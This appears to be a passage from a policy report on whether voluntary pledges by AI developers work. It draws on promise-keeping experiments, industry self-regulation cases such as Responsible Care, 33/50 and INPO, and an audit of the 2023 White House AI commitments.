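A company might also make a pledge because it wants a law. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes the general strategy. A firm can profit from something that raises everyone's costs, as long as it hurts competitors more.

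Suppose Arden already spends 3 a year on safety tests because of its pledge, and Brook spends nothing. A law requiring the same tests would add nothing to Arden's testing costs but would cost Brook 5, because Brook has no testing staff and would have to hire some quickly. If Brook then raised its prices and customers worth 2 switched to Arden, Arden would gain overall even if the law also brought it 1 in extra paperwork.

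Size can have the same effect. A compliance department that costs $4 million a year takes 0.04 percent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, and 20 percent at a start-up that earns $20 million. Han and colleagues likewise warn that heavy regulation makes it harder for new companies to enter a market and can leave a few large ones in control.

A company that wants to forestall regulation should oppose or try to weaken a law that copies its pledge. One that wants to burden its rivals should support the law. But so should a company that is stuck in a prisoner's dilemma and would prefer everyone to slow down, since a legal penalty above 2 would raise its own payoff and its rival's from 3 to 6. An observer therefore can't tell from an endorsement which of these two motives a company has.

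The details of the rules a company asks for are evidence of its motives. A company that mainly wants to burden its rivals will favour rules that match what it already does, with few exemptions for smaller competitors. If a company asks for a rule that would force it to change its own conduct at real expense, self-interest becomes a less likely explanation, unless the rule would hurt its rivals even more.

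## Experiments: promises in laboratory games and surveys on support for regulation

In prisoner's dilemma experiments, participants, mostly students, keep unenforced promises far more often than they would if they cared only about their own payoff, in which case such promises would change nothing. Experimenters can test this directly because they set the payoffs and decide who can make promises. How often participants keep their promises depends on how much they could gain by cheating and on what the experimenters let them say to one another.

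### Agreements with and without fines

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied promises in a game about a shared resource, such as a fishing ground. In each round, eight participants each divided their tokens between a private activity, which paid a fixed 5 cents per token, and the shared resource, which paid less per token as the group put in more. The group earned the most with 36 tokens in the resource, but players who considered only their own earnings would put in 8 each, or 64 in total.

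Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, reported the results as a share of the most the group could have gained from the resource. When each player had 10 tokens a round and nobody could talk, groups got 37 percent. The experimenters then let players talk face to face before each further round and return to their terminals to decide anonymously. Groups now got close to 100 percent, and players broke their agreements on 19 of 368 occasions, or about 5 percent.

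After each round, the players learned the group's total but not who had cheated, so they could only complain to everyone that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon". Ostrom found that cheaters tended to return to the agreed level after hearing this.

With 25 tokens each, players could do more damage and had more to gain by cheating. The table shows how these groups did under different rules. A score below zero means the players would have earned more by leaving the resource alone.

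| What the players could do | Share of the best possible gain |
|---|---|
| Invest, without talking | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Fine one another, without talking | 39%, but no improvement after the cost of fines |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 85%, or 69% after the cost of fines |
| Agree on their own fines (four groups) | 93% |
| Had that option but made no such agreement (two groups) | 56% |

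Fines did little without an agreement. Players paid 5 to 20 cents to fine someone else 10 to 80 cents, and a few used fines to take revenge on people they suspected of having fined them. Talk without fines worked much better, although the rate of broken agreements rose from 5 to 13 percent when players had 25 tokens instead of 10.

The 93 percent is the hardest result in the table to interpret, though it looks like the strongest. Ostrom offered six groups the chance to write their own rules, and four did. Those four broke their agreements 4 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the other two. But the four may have been more cooperative to begin with, which is the same selection problem as with companies that sign pledges. The comparison between talking and not talking is more reliable because the experimenters decided which rounds allowed talk.

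*Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes a later experiment, with a different payoff structure, in which nonbinding agreements increased cooperation but fines did not, whether or not the players could also make agreements. In the simulations by Han and colleagues, agreements needed competitors who would punish cheats, but people in the laboratory kept most of their agreements without such punishment.

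### Why people keep promises

Ostrom's players could see whether the group as a whole was cheating. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, removed even this check. Their game has two players, here called Ann and Ben, who meet once and never learn each other's identity:

1. Ben may write Ann a message.
2. Ann chooses Out, which gives them $5 each, or In, which leaves the outcome to Ben.
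3. Ben decides whether to roll a die, without knowing what Ann chose. If Ann is in and he doesn't roll, he gets $14 and she gets nothing. If he rolls, he gets $10, and she gets $12 unless the die shows a one, in which case she gets nothing.

If Ann ends up with nothing, she can't tell whether Ben cheated her or rolled a one. Ben therefore risks nothing by not rolling, while rolling costs him $4. If he were selfish, he would never roll, whatever he had written.

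Without messages, 20 of 45 Bens rolled (44 percent), compared with 28 of 42 (67 percent) when Ben could write to Ann. The share of pairs in which Ann came in and Ben rolled rose from 20 percent to 50 percent. Charness and Dufwenberg then raised the payment for Out to $7 each, which made trusting Ben less attractive, and messages still raised the share of Bens who rolled from 25 percent to 49 percent. Messages from Ann to Ben had no measurable effect on what Ben did.

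Most of the messages that seemed to matter contained a promise or a statement of intent. Across both versions, 79 percent of the Bens who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 percent of those who could have promised but didn't. This gap may partly reflect honest people being more willing to promise, but being able to write a message also changed what some people did. The overall share who rolled rose from 34 percent to 57 percent, and it would have stayed the same if the messages had only revealed who was honest.

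Charness and Dufwenberg explain this by *guilt aversion*, a dislike of giving people less than they expected. Let *p* be Ben's guess of how likely Ann thought he was to roll. Since rolling is worth $10 to her on average, not rolling gives her 10*p* dollars less than Ben thinks she expected. If *g* measures how much this bothers him, he will roll when:

*10 > 14 − g × 10p*

Suppose *g* is 0.6. If Ben thinks Ann saw a 50 percent chance that he would roll, not rolling is worth 14 − 3 = 11 to him, and he keeps the money. If he thinks his promise raised her estimate to 80 percent, not rolling is worth only 14 − 4.8 = 9.2, and he rolls. The data fit this pattern. With messages and the $5 option, Bens who rolled guessed on average that the Anns who came in had expected 73 percent of Bens to roll, while Bens who didn't roll guessed 45 percent.

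Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises*, disagrees and argues that people want to keep their word for its own sake. He designed an experiment to separate the promise from the expectations it creates, and concluded that changed expectations could not account for the promise's effect.

The two explanations have different implications for companies. If guilt aversion is right, a developer will find a pledge harder to break the more it thinks others believed it. If Vanberg is right, the pledge restrains the people who made it whatever others expected, but not necessarily their successors.

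The wording of a promise also matters. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg replaced free-form messages with a prewritten promise that one player could choose to send. Players then behaved much as they had with no messages at all. This is a reason to doubt the value of a standard text that a company merely signs, though negotiating a pledge usually takes more effort than sending a prewritten sentence.

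Neither explanation depends on reputation. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the 2006 experiment, designed to remove any concern about what an outside observer might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. A company has reputational reasons to keep its word that these students lacked. But the students were moved by a private feeling, which a manager may set aside if he thinks his duty is to the shareholders.

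### Pledge and review

Ann gained if Ben kept his promise, and she was not his competitor. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, studied a situation closer to a race, where each player gains by letting the others make sacrifices. They modelled the experiment on the Paris climate agreement, under which countries set their own targets and review one another's progress.

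Five players each start with €19 plus 20 chips, five worth 10 cents each and fifteen worth €1 each. Players can keep or contribute each chip. Every contributed chip pays 5 cents to each of the five players. If the group contributes 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, a catastrophe costs every player €20. Each chip above 50 lowers the chance of the catastrophe by 2 percentage points, until it reaches zero at 100.

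The game runs as follows:

1. Each player proposes a target for the whole group, and the median proposal becomes the target.
2. Each player pledges a number of chips. Neither the target nor the pledge is binding.
3. Each player contributes some chips and sees what the others gave.
4. Each player may contribute more.
5. A computer spins a wheel to decide whether the catastrophe happens.

An expensive chip costs its owner €1. Once the group has passed 50, contributing it brings each player 5 cents plus a reduction in expected loss of 40 cents (2 percent of €20). The contributor gets back 45 cents of his €1, while the group as a whole gains €2.25. If all five contribute everything, each ends with €24. If four do so and the fifth keeps all his chips, he can expect:

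*19 + 15.50 + (80 × 0.05) − (0.4 × 20) = €30.50*

If nobody contributes, each ends with €14.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma with five players.

Barrett and Dannenberg divided 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into 39 groups. In some groups the students played the game as described. In others they also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, either after the pledges, between the two rounds of contributions or at the end. The grades didn't affect anyone's payment.

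Grading affected players' proposals and pledges more than their contributions. Players who knew that grades would come after the pledges or at the end proposed group targets about 13 chips higher than the 79 proposed without grading. Higher targets led to higher pledges. But contributions did not clearly rise in any of the three versions with grading. The largest increase, 19 percent, came when grading took place at the end, and it reduced the average chance of catastrophe from 84 percent to 62 percent. This result was of borderline statistical significance. With about ten groups in each version, the increase could be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed real effects in the other two versions.

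Players in the comparison groups also made pledges, so the experiment measures the effect of adding public grading to a pledge, but not the effect of pledging itself.

In every version, the average pledge was below the group's target, and the average contribution was below the average pledge. The six worst groups pledged about 75 chips each and contributed 50 or fewer. Low pledges predicted players' contributions much better than high pledges did. With one exception, players who pledged little also gave little, while some who pledged a lot gave a lot and others gave very little. On this evidence, an observer should learn more from a developer's refusal to promise something than from its promise.

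The players were slow to apply this lesson. Before anyone had contributed, they gave better grades to players who pledged more. Halfway through, their grades depended only on contributions. At the end, among players who had contributed the same amount, they gave worse grades to those who had pledged more, because high pledges had so often gone unfulfilled. Journalists who cover a pledge on the day it is announced are in the same position as the players when they graded before any contributions.

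#### How players responded to one another

The same experiment offers some evidence on rivals. When the other players' pledges were one chip higher on average, a player expected about half a chip more from each of them. Players contributed about 0.8 of a chip more for each extra chip they expected. Multiplying these two figures suggests that players contributed about 0.4 of a chip more when everyone else pledged one more chip.

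Most players therefore matched restraint when they expected it from others, though they could have earned more by exploiting it. They behaved as if they were in an assurance game, although the payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma. These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison between graded and ungraded groups, because Barrett and Dannenberg assigned the grading but not the pledges or the expectations, and cooperative people may expect others to cooperate too.

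Players also match low contributions. Barrett and Dannenberg classed players who gave five or fewer chips in the first round of contributions as free riders. The 11 groups that contributed at least 75 chips had one free rider in total, while the six worst groups averaged 1.7 each. One or two free riders almost guaranteed a bad result, partly because the other players gave less in the second round after seeing how little the free riders had given.

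### Surveys on support for regulation

None of these games includes a government. To find out whether a pledge weakens support for a law, researchers use survey experiments, in which they choose at random who reads about the pledge. Suppose 60 percent of people who read only about a harm want a law against it, compared with 50 percent of those who also read about a company's pledge. Reading about the pledge reduced support by 10 percentage points. Selection can't explain the gap, because neither the companies nor the respondents decided who read about the pledge.

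*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports experiments using this method with voters, activists and government officials. Reading about companies' fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined the programme.

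This supports the second half of the theory of forestalled regulation, which the evidence on toxic chemicals did not test. It also suggests that even a weak pledge can reduce demand for a law. Because full participation matters, a pledge that some prominent companies have not signed, such as the White House accord of September 2026, would probably do less to forestall a law than one signed by the whole industry.

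*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) is a study of Swiss voters, and its title is its main finding. Public opinion affects law more directly in Switzerland than in most countries because voters decide many questions by referendum.

A change in survey answers is weak evidence that a law would change. Respondents read a short description and answer minutes later, without hearing an opponent argue that the programme is weak or that companies have broken earlier promises. Legislators hear from lobbyists on both sides, have to trade one bill against another, and may care more about a few donors or a party leader than about average opinion. Malhotra and colleagues partly answer this objection by including officials, but officials give up nothing when they change their minds on a questionnaire.

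Findings about the environment may also not apply to AI. People have had decades to form opinions about pollution, and their views on AI may be easier to change in either direction. Someone who has just read about an AI system breaking into another company's computers might find a pledge reassuring, or might take it as an admission that the danger is real.

### From students to AI developers

One objection to the laboratory games is that the players are students and the sums are small. Participants in the die-rolling experiment earned $16 on average for about an hour, including $5 for turning up. Studies with other participants partly answer this objection. Mestelman (2014), in *Appropriate from a Common Pool Resource*, notes that researchers have also run such games with people who earn their living from shared resources. In one series, Juan-Camilo Cardenas ran the shared-resource game in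 rural schoolhouses in Colombia with more than 200 users of local forests, and the outcomes were broadly consistent with those from university students.

The stakes in these experiments are far smaller than the profits of a leading AI company, though. The closest evidence is that Ostrom's players broke agreements more often when they had more tokens, which suggests that people are less likely to keep promises as the gains from cheating grow. A company's decisions also depend on its board, investors and lawyers, most of whom never made the promise.

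Developers also differ from students in ways that should make promises more effective. Ann and Ben met once, whereas developers deal with one another for years and can retaliate. They can also see some of what their rivals do. A pledge not to release a certain kind of model is like a contribution of chips, since everyone finds out whether the company kept it. A pledge to test a model thoroughly inside the company is more like Ben's decision to roll the die, because if the model later causes harm, outsiders may not be able to tell whether the tests were careless or the company was unlucky. An embedded evaluator would be useful mainly for seeing whether the company had tested the model as promised.

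Ostrom's groups did best when players met before each round and agreed on a joint plan, but antitrust law makes such meetings risky for competing companies. A unilateral declaration involves no meeting and is closer to Ben's message. Ann had every reason to welcome that message, but a rival developer may see an announcement of restraint as a chance to get ahead.

The number of players is one of the better matches between these games and AI development. Barrett and Dannenberg used groups of five, which is about the number of companies at the frontier of AI. If developers respond to one another as those students did, a single company that continues at full speed could lead the others to give up their restraint.

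## Statistical and historical studies of self-regulation in other industries

Chemical companies, carmakers and nuclear operators have made voluntary commitments for decades. The chemical industry is the easiest of the three to study because American plants must publish their toxic releases whether or not their owners promised to reduce them. Researchers can therefore use data from thousands of plants to compare companies that made a pledge with companies that didn't.

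### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most Americans didn't distinguish between chemical companies, and the share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade group, responded in October 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt it to stay in the association.

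Under the Responsible Care programme, members of the US Chemical Manufacturers Association accepted ten principles and six codes, which covered pollution, accidents, workers' health and dealings with neighbours, suppliers and customers. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could satisfy the rule on reducing waste by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

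King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using data on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of these firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

To account for differences in toxicity, King and Lenox weighted each chemical by the smallest accidental spill that a company must report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit each year, and scored every plant by how far above or below that figure it was.

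The companies that joined were larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than those that didn't, so they had more to lose from the industry's poor reputation. They also polluted more than expected for their size and branch of the industry. From 1990 on, they improved more slowly than non-members.

King and Lenox also tried a method that controls for lasting differences between firms. The gap between members and non-members was then too small to distinguish from chance. However, this method uses only firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up its members' progress than that it slowed their progress.

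The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, but members of the programme cleaned up no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. The fall in the total could therefore be mistaken for a success of the programme. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, in which case the pledge changed the conduct of rivals more than that of the companies that made it. They also suggest that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier at the start than they were.

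### How a pledge without sanctions attracts poor performers

Suppose a dirty chemical company expects to lose 6 to lawsuits, boycotts and inspections, and a clean one expects to lose 1. Joining a programme costs 1 in fees and paperwork and halves a member's expected losses, because outsiders can see which companies are members but not how much they pollute. The dirty company could also spend 4 to become as clean as the other.

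| The dirty company's choice | Spending | Expected losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Do nothing** | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| **Clean up, stay out** | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| **Join, don't clean up** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Join and clean up** | 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

The dirty company would clean up if there were no programme, but with one, its cheapest choice is to join and keep polluting. The clean company stays out, because it would pay 1 to save 0.5. The programme has attracted the worse company, which economists call adverse selection, and removed its reason to improve, which they call moral hazard. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses both as obstacles to self-regulation, along with free riding. If an inspector expelled members that didn't clean up, the dirty company would go back to cleaning up.

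Some companies join for better reasons. King and Lenox give the example of Du Pont, which was so large that it might gain from improving the industry's reputation even if smaller firms contributed nothing. A dirty company may also join because it has the most to learn from the others. The members can therefore include both the most committed companies and those that most need to deflect criticism, and an outsider can't easily tell them apart.

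### Correcting for who joined

If heavy polluters joined Responsible Care because they found pollution hard to reduce, a simple comparison of members with non-members would make the program look worse than it was. To address this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for factors that affected whether a company joined but not how much a particular plant polluted.

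Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain the method in an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, with the example of Dow Chemical. If local officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up its plant there, Dow will find it cheaper to meet Responsible Care's standards and become more likely to join. All its plants then become members, including one in Louisiana, where the New Jersey officials have no power. If many plants like the one in Louisiana become cleaner after pressure elsewhere brings their owners into the programme, the programme is probably the cause. The researchers also used whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since such companies were likely to stay for the lobbying and other services.

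Gamper-Rabindran and Finger studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the estimated increase was equivalent to nearly four years of reductions.

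The size of this effect is uncertain. The earlier draft, which covered fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee, found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The method would fail if Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to plants in Louisiana, because pressure in New Jersey would then reduce pollution in Louisiana directly. Statistical tests showed no sign of this but couldn't rule it out. Still, neither version found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

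The programme seems to have done better on safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method and found that the programme improved members' safety performance. One possible reason is that a company pays for much of the damage when its plant explodes, while its neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. Companies would therefore already want to prevent accidents, and shared safety advice would help them do so.

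In 2002 the association's representative told The Duke Chronicle, in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, that it had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added mandatory security rules with outside verification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* reports that the association required independent certification of every member from 2005. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report as saying that his research with Lenox directly helped improve the programme. If so, public data led to reforms that the members' own reports had not prompted.

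### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to the heads of thousands of companies, asking them to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It wanted releases to fall 33 percent from 1988 levels by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. About 1,300 companies agreed. The EPA set no targets for individual companies and no penalty for dropping out, and it rewarded participants with publicity and certificates.

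The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50 percent goal in 1994, a year early. But reductions were measured from 1988 and the programme began in 1991, so any cuts that companies made in between also counted toward the goal.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for which firms chose to join, they found that participation reduced toxic releases. It also lowered the firms' current return on investment, though investors expected higher profits in the long run.

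Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, reached the opposite conclusion using data up to 1995 on firms from 19 industry groups. They found that the programme had attracted some of the worst polluters, but attributed the fall in releases to a trend independent of it.

Later studies looked at individual plants, because the EPA counted a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part. *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) examined 2,034 plants owned by participating companies and found that those that had made their own commitment did no better than those that hadn't. *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) found that participating plants reduced their releases significantly faster than others.

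Unlike Vidovic and Khanna, Bi and Khanna included plants whose owners had never joined. If a chief executive who joined then told every plant to cut pollution, Bi and Khanna could detect the effect, but Vidovic and Khanna would see little difference between plants that all had the same instructions. The dispute over 33/50 is therefore still unresolved. A 2007 review of several voluntary programmes, published in Resources, the magazine of a Washington research institute, concluded that "truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvements is lacking".

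### Promises under a regulator's eye

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies keep promises to police their own legal compliance. They looked at American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had made this commitment. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely to when they had a poor record of obeying the law.

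Short and Toffel also found that plants kept their promises more often when they had made them without an explicit threat of punishment. This finding and the benefit of close surveillance can both hold. A company that volunteers to improve is more likely to mean it than one that promises under threat, which may only want the threat to go away, and frequent inspections then make it harder for the volunteer to neglect the work. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

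### European carmakers

In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, known as ACEA, promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. The average for new cars in the European Union was about 186 grams in 1995. The European Commission accepted the promise in place of a law but said it would propose one if the carmakers fell short. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009.

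Progress was good at first but slowed, and in February 2007 the Commission announced it would legislate. New cars sold in 2008 emitted an average of about 154 grams, so the industry had cut 32 of the 46 grams needed, or about 70 percent.

In April 2009 the EU adopted Regulation 443/2009, which set an average of 130 grams, phased in from 2012 to 2015. ACEA's promise had applied to the industry as a whole, so a company that did nothing could hope that others would make up the difference. The regulation gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars, and set a fine for missing it. The fine rose from €5 per car for the first gram over the target to €95 for each gram after the third. A company that sold a million cars and missed by 5 grams would owe €235 million.

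Average emissions fell to about 120 grams in 2015. They had fallen by 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by almost 5 grams a year after that. The law was only one cause of the faster decline, because the recession and government payments for scrapping old cars also led people to buy smaller cars. The figures come from laboratory tests, and the gap between test results and emissions on the road grew a great deal over the same years.

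The carmakers' promise probably delayed regulation, since the Commission agreed to wait, but it also helped the EU prepare the law. By 2009 the EU had ten years of measurements and a public target that the industry had called achievable.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect one another's plants. Every company that operated a commercial reactor joined.

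INPO sends a team of specialists, including staff from other utilities, to each plant about every two years. The team watches people work, lists faults and gives the plant a grade. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but it has presented them at private meetings of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant must face colleagues whose businesses could be ruined by another accident. A poor grade can also cost money, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer owned by the utilities, has used the grades in setting premiums. It has also required INPO membership.

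The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs both with its power to shut a reactor down. The political scientist Joseph Rees, whose account King and Lenox summarise, called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

American reactors ran at about 56 percent of their capacity in 1980 and 88 percent in 2000, and unplanned shutdowns became much rarer. Rees credited INPO with greatly reducing the risk of accidents, but his evidence comes from the history of one industry, and the NRC also imposed many new rules after 1979. Because every utility joined INPO at about the same time, nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

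### Scientists who stopped their own research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better.

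Influenza researchers made a similar decision in 2012. Laboratories in Rotterdam and Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which suggested that a version might spread between people. After an American advisory board objected to publishing the full details, 39 researchers, including the heads of both laboratories, announced a 60-day pause in this research that eventually lasted a year.

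| | Recombinant DNA | H5N1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who stopped** | Biologists worldwide, at the request of 11 colleagues | 39 influenza researchers and their laboratories |
| **What they stopped** | Adding certain toxin, drug-resistance or animal-virus genes to bacteria | Experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals |
| **How long** | July 1974 to February 1975 | January 2012 to January 2013 |
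| **Who checked** | No inspector; colleagues and funders | No inspector; colleagues and funders |
| **Rules that followed** | US National Institutes of Health guidelines, June 1976 | US review policy, March 2012; US funding rules, February 2013 |

Berg later wrote that scientists had universally followed the 1974 moratorium. He had an interest in saying so, and nobody inspected laboratories to check. But few groups could do the work, and most knew what the others were doing.

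About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with safety precautions that became stricter as the expected danger rose. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned this approach into guidelines. A university laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants, while private companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered several bills on the research in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. The scientists' restraint may have helped prevent a law, though they also lobbied against the bills and presented new evidence that the risks were lower than they had feared.

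Researchers' voluntary pause on H5N1 experiments gave officials time to write rules, but the officials later decided that those rules weren't enough. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding a wider group of experiments that could make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous, and it didn't lift this funding pause until December 2017.

### What the successes had in common, and how AI compares

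INPO and the two moratoria look like the clearest successes, but three cases are a small sample, and historians may be more likely to write about pledges that seemed to work.

In each case, nearly everyone whose conduct mattered took part. AI has a similar advantage because there are few frontier developers, but the White House accord showed that large companies may not all join the same commitment.

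The participants also lost few customers by showing restraint. In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators approved, so a company that shut a reactor for repairs didn't lose customers to a less cautious utility nearby. Biologists competed to publish first, but the moratoria held back all the leading groups at once. AI developers, however, sell similar products to the same customers, who can switch within days. In this respect they resemble chemical companies and carmakers much more than nuclear utilities.

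Nuclear operators knew that one company's accident could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may be in the same position, especially after their models' break-ins in summer 2026. But chemical companies also shared a bad reputation, which led them to create Responsible Care. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think of the industry instead of reducing its pollution. A shared threat gives companies a reason to make a joint promise, but it is weaker evidence that they will keep it.

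Outside checks made it much easier to learn whether self-regulation had worked. Researchers discovered Responsible Care's poor results only because a law required every plant to publish its emissions, and official tests showed that the carmakers had missed their target. AI developers have no equivalent of the toxic release inventory, but embedded evaluators could inspect them as INPO's visiting teams inspect reactors. To match INPO, the evaluators would need to be able to report serious problems to a regulator or the other developers.

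Nuclear operators also depended on the NRC, which could close a reactor, and academic biologists on the NIH, which could end a grant. In his article for Tuck School of Business, King likewise found that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, usually have third parties check compliance, and give members a forum for changing the rules. American AI developers don't need a federal licence that a regulator could withdraw, and the White House accord has no legal force. Their money comes from customers and investors, many of whom want new models sooner. Regulators in Europe and in some US states have more power over them than the accord gives the federal government, but far less than the NRC has over a reactor.

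The moratoria were also easy to understand. A biologist who read the 1974 letter knew which experiments to avoid and could carry on with the rest of her work. Responsible Care called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, and the carmakers promised an exact number but didn't divide it among themselves. AI pledges also vary in how specific they are. An evaluator with access to a developer's computing records could check in an afternoon whether it had kept a promise not to begin pretraining before a certain date, but a promise to keep improving its safeguards would be much harder to check.

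## Audits of whether AI developers keep their commitments

Unlike chemical plant operators, AI developers choose most of what they publish about their own conduct, so rivals and governments often can't tell whether a company is keeping a pledge. This limits how much the pledge can change what they expect the company to do.

### The 2023 White House pledges

After the first seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more joined in September and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 on what they had published by the end of 2024. The pledges contain eight commitments:

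| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Red-teaming** | Have staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangers | 35% |
| **Information sharing** | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
| **Security of model weights** | Protect unreleased weights from theft, including by employees | 17% |
| **Third-party reporting** | Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | 34% |
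| **Provenance** | Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| **Public reporting** | Publish their models' abilities, limits and safety tests | 64% |
| **Societal risks** | Support safety research, privacy and the protection of children | 55% |
| **Society's greatest challenges** | Support work on problems such as climate change, and educate the public | 35% |

The pledges don't specify what a company must do to satisfy them. Wang and colleagues therefore divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a passage of the original text, and scored 16 companies on each, making 480 judgements. They read the companies' blog posts, technical reports and policies, and used an AI search tool to look for documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each score depends on what the company disclosed.

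Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 percent. The scoring was less reliable than that figure suggests, because two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. The team settled the other 117 by discussion and attributed many of the disagreements to the pledges' vague wording.

### One indicator, from promise to score

The companies promised to protect model weights by, among other things, "establishing a robust insider threat detection program" that matched the protection of their most valuable trade secrets. Such a program might detect an engineer copying the weights of an unreleased model.

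Wang and colleagues turned this into a score as follows:

1. They made the insider programme one of three indicators for the security of model weights. The other two were secure storage and limits on which employees have access.
2. They decided that a company would get the point if it had an insider threat programme covering its models or AI services.
3. They found that Anthropic's safety framework mentions an insider risk programme, and gave Anthropic the point.
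4. They found nothing that tied such a programme to Nova, Amazon's main family of models, and gave Amazon a zero.

Anthropic earned two of the three points for this commitment, including the one for secure storage. It missed the point for limiting access because its framework describes access controls but doesn't specifically apply them to model weights. Its score of 67 percent tied with OpenAI's and Microsoft's for the highest.

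The test in step 2 is easier to meet than the promise because it leaves out the word "robust" and the comparison with trade secrets, neither of which an outsider could check. Anthropic's point is therefore evidence that it has a programme, but not that the programme would catch the engineer.

### Who scored well

OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each got 67 percent. No other company got more than 53 percent, and Apple came last with 13.

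The average score was about 53 percent, though Wang and colleagues give 52 percent in the online abstract, 54 percent in the published paper's abstract and 53.3 percent in its results. Their average for the security of model weights varies more, from 17 percent in the abstract to 23 percent in the results. The whole gap comes from Palantir, which the text lists among 11 companies that scored zero but the tables give full marks.

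Some of those zeros are less alarming. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the pledge makes little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models. Meta publicly released the weights of its main models at the time, so it had less to protect than OpenAI, although the pledge also covered weights it had not yet released.

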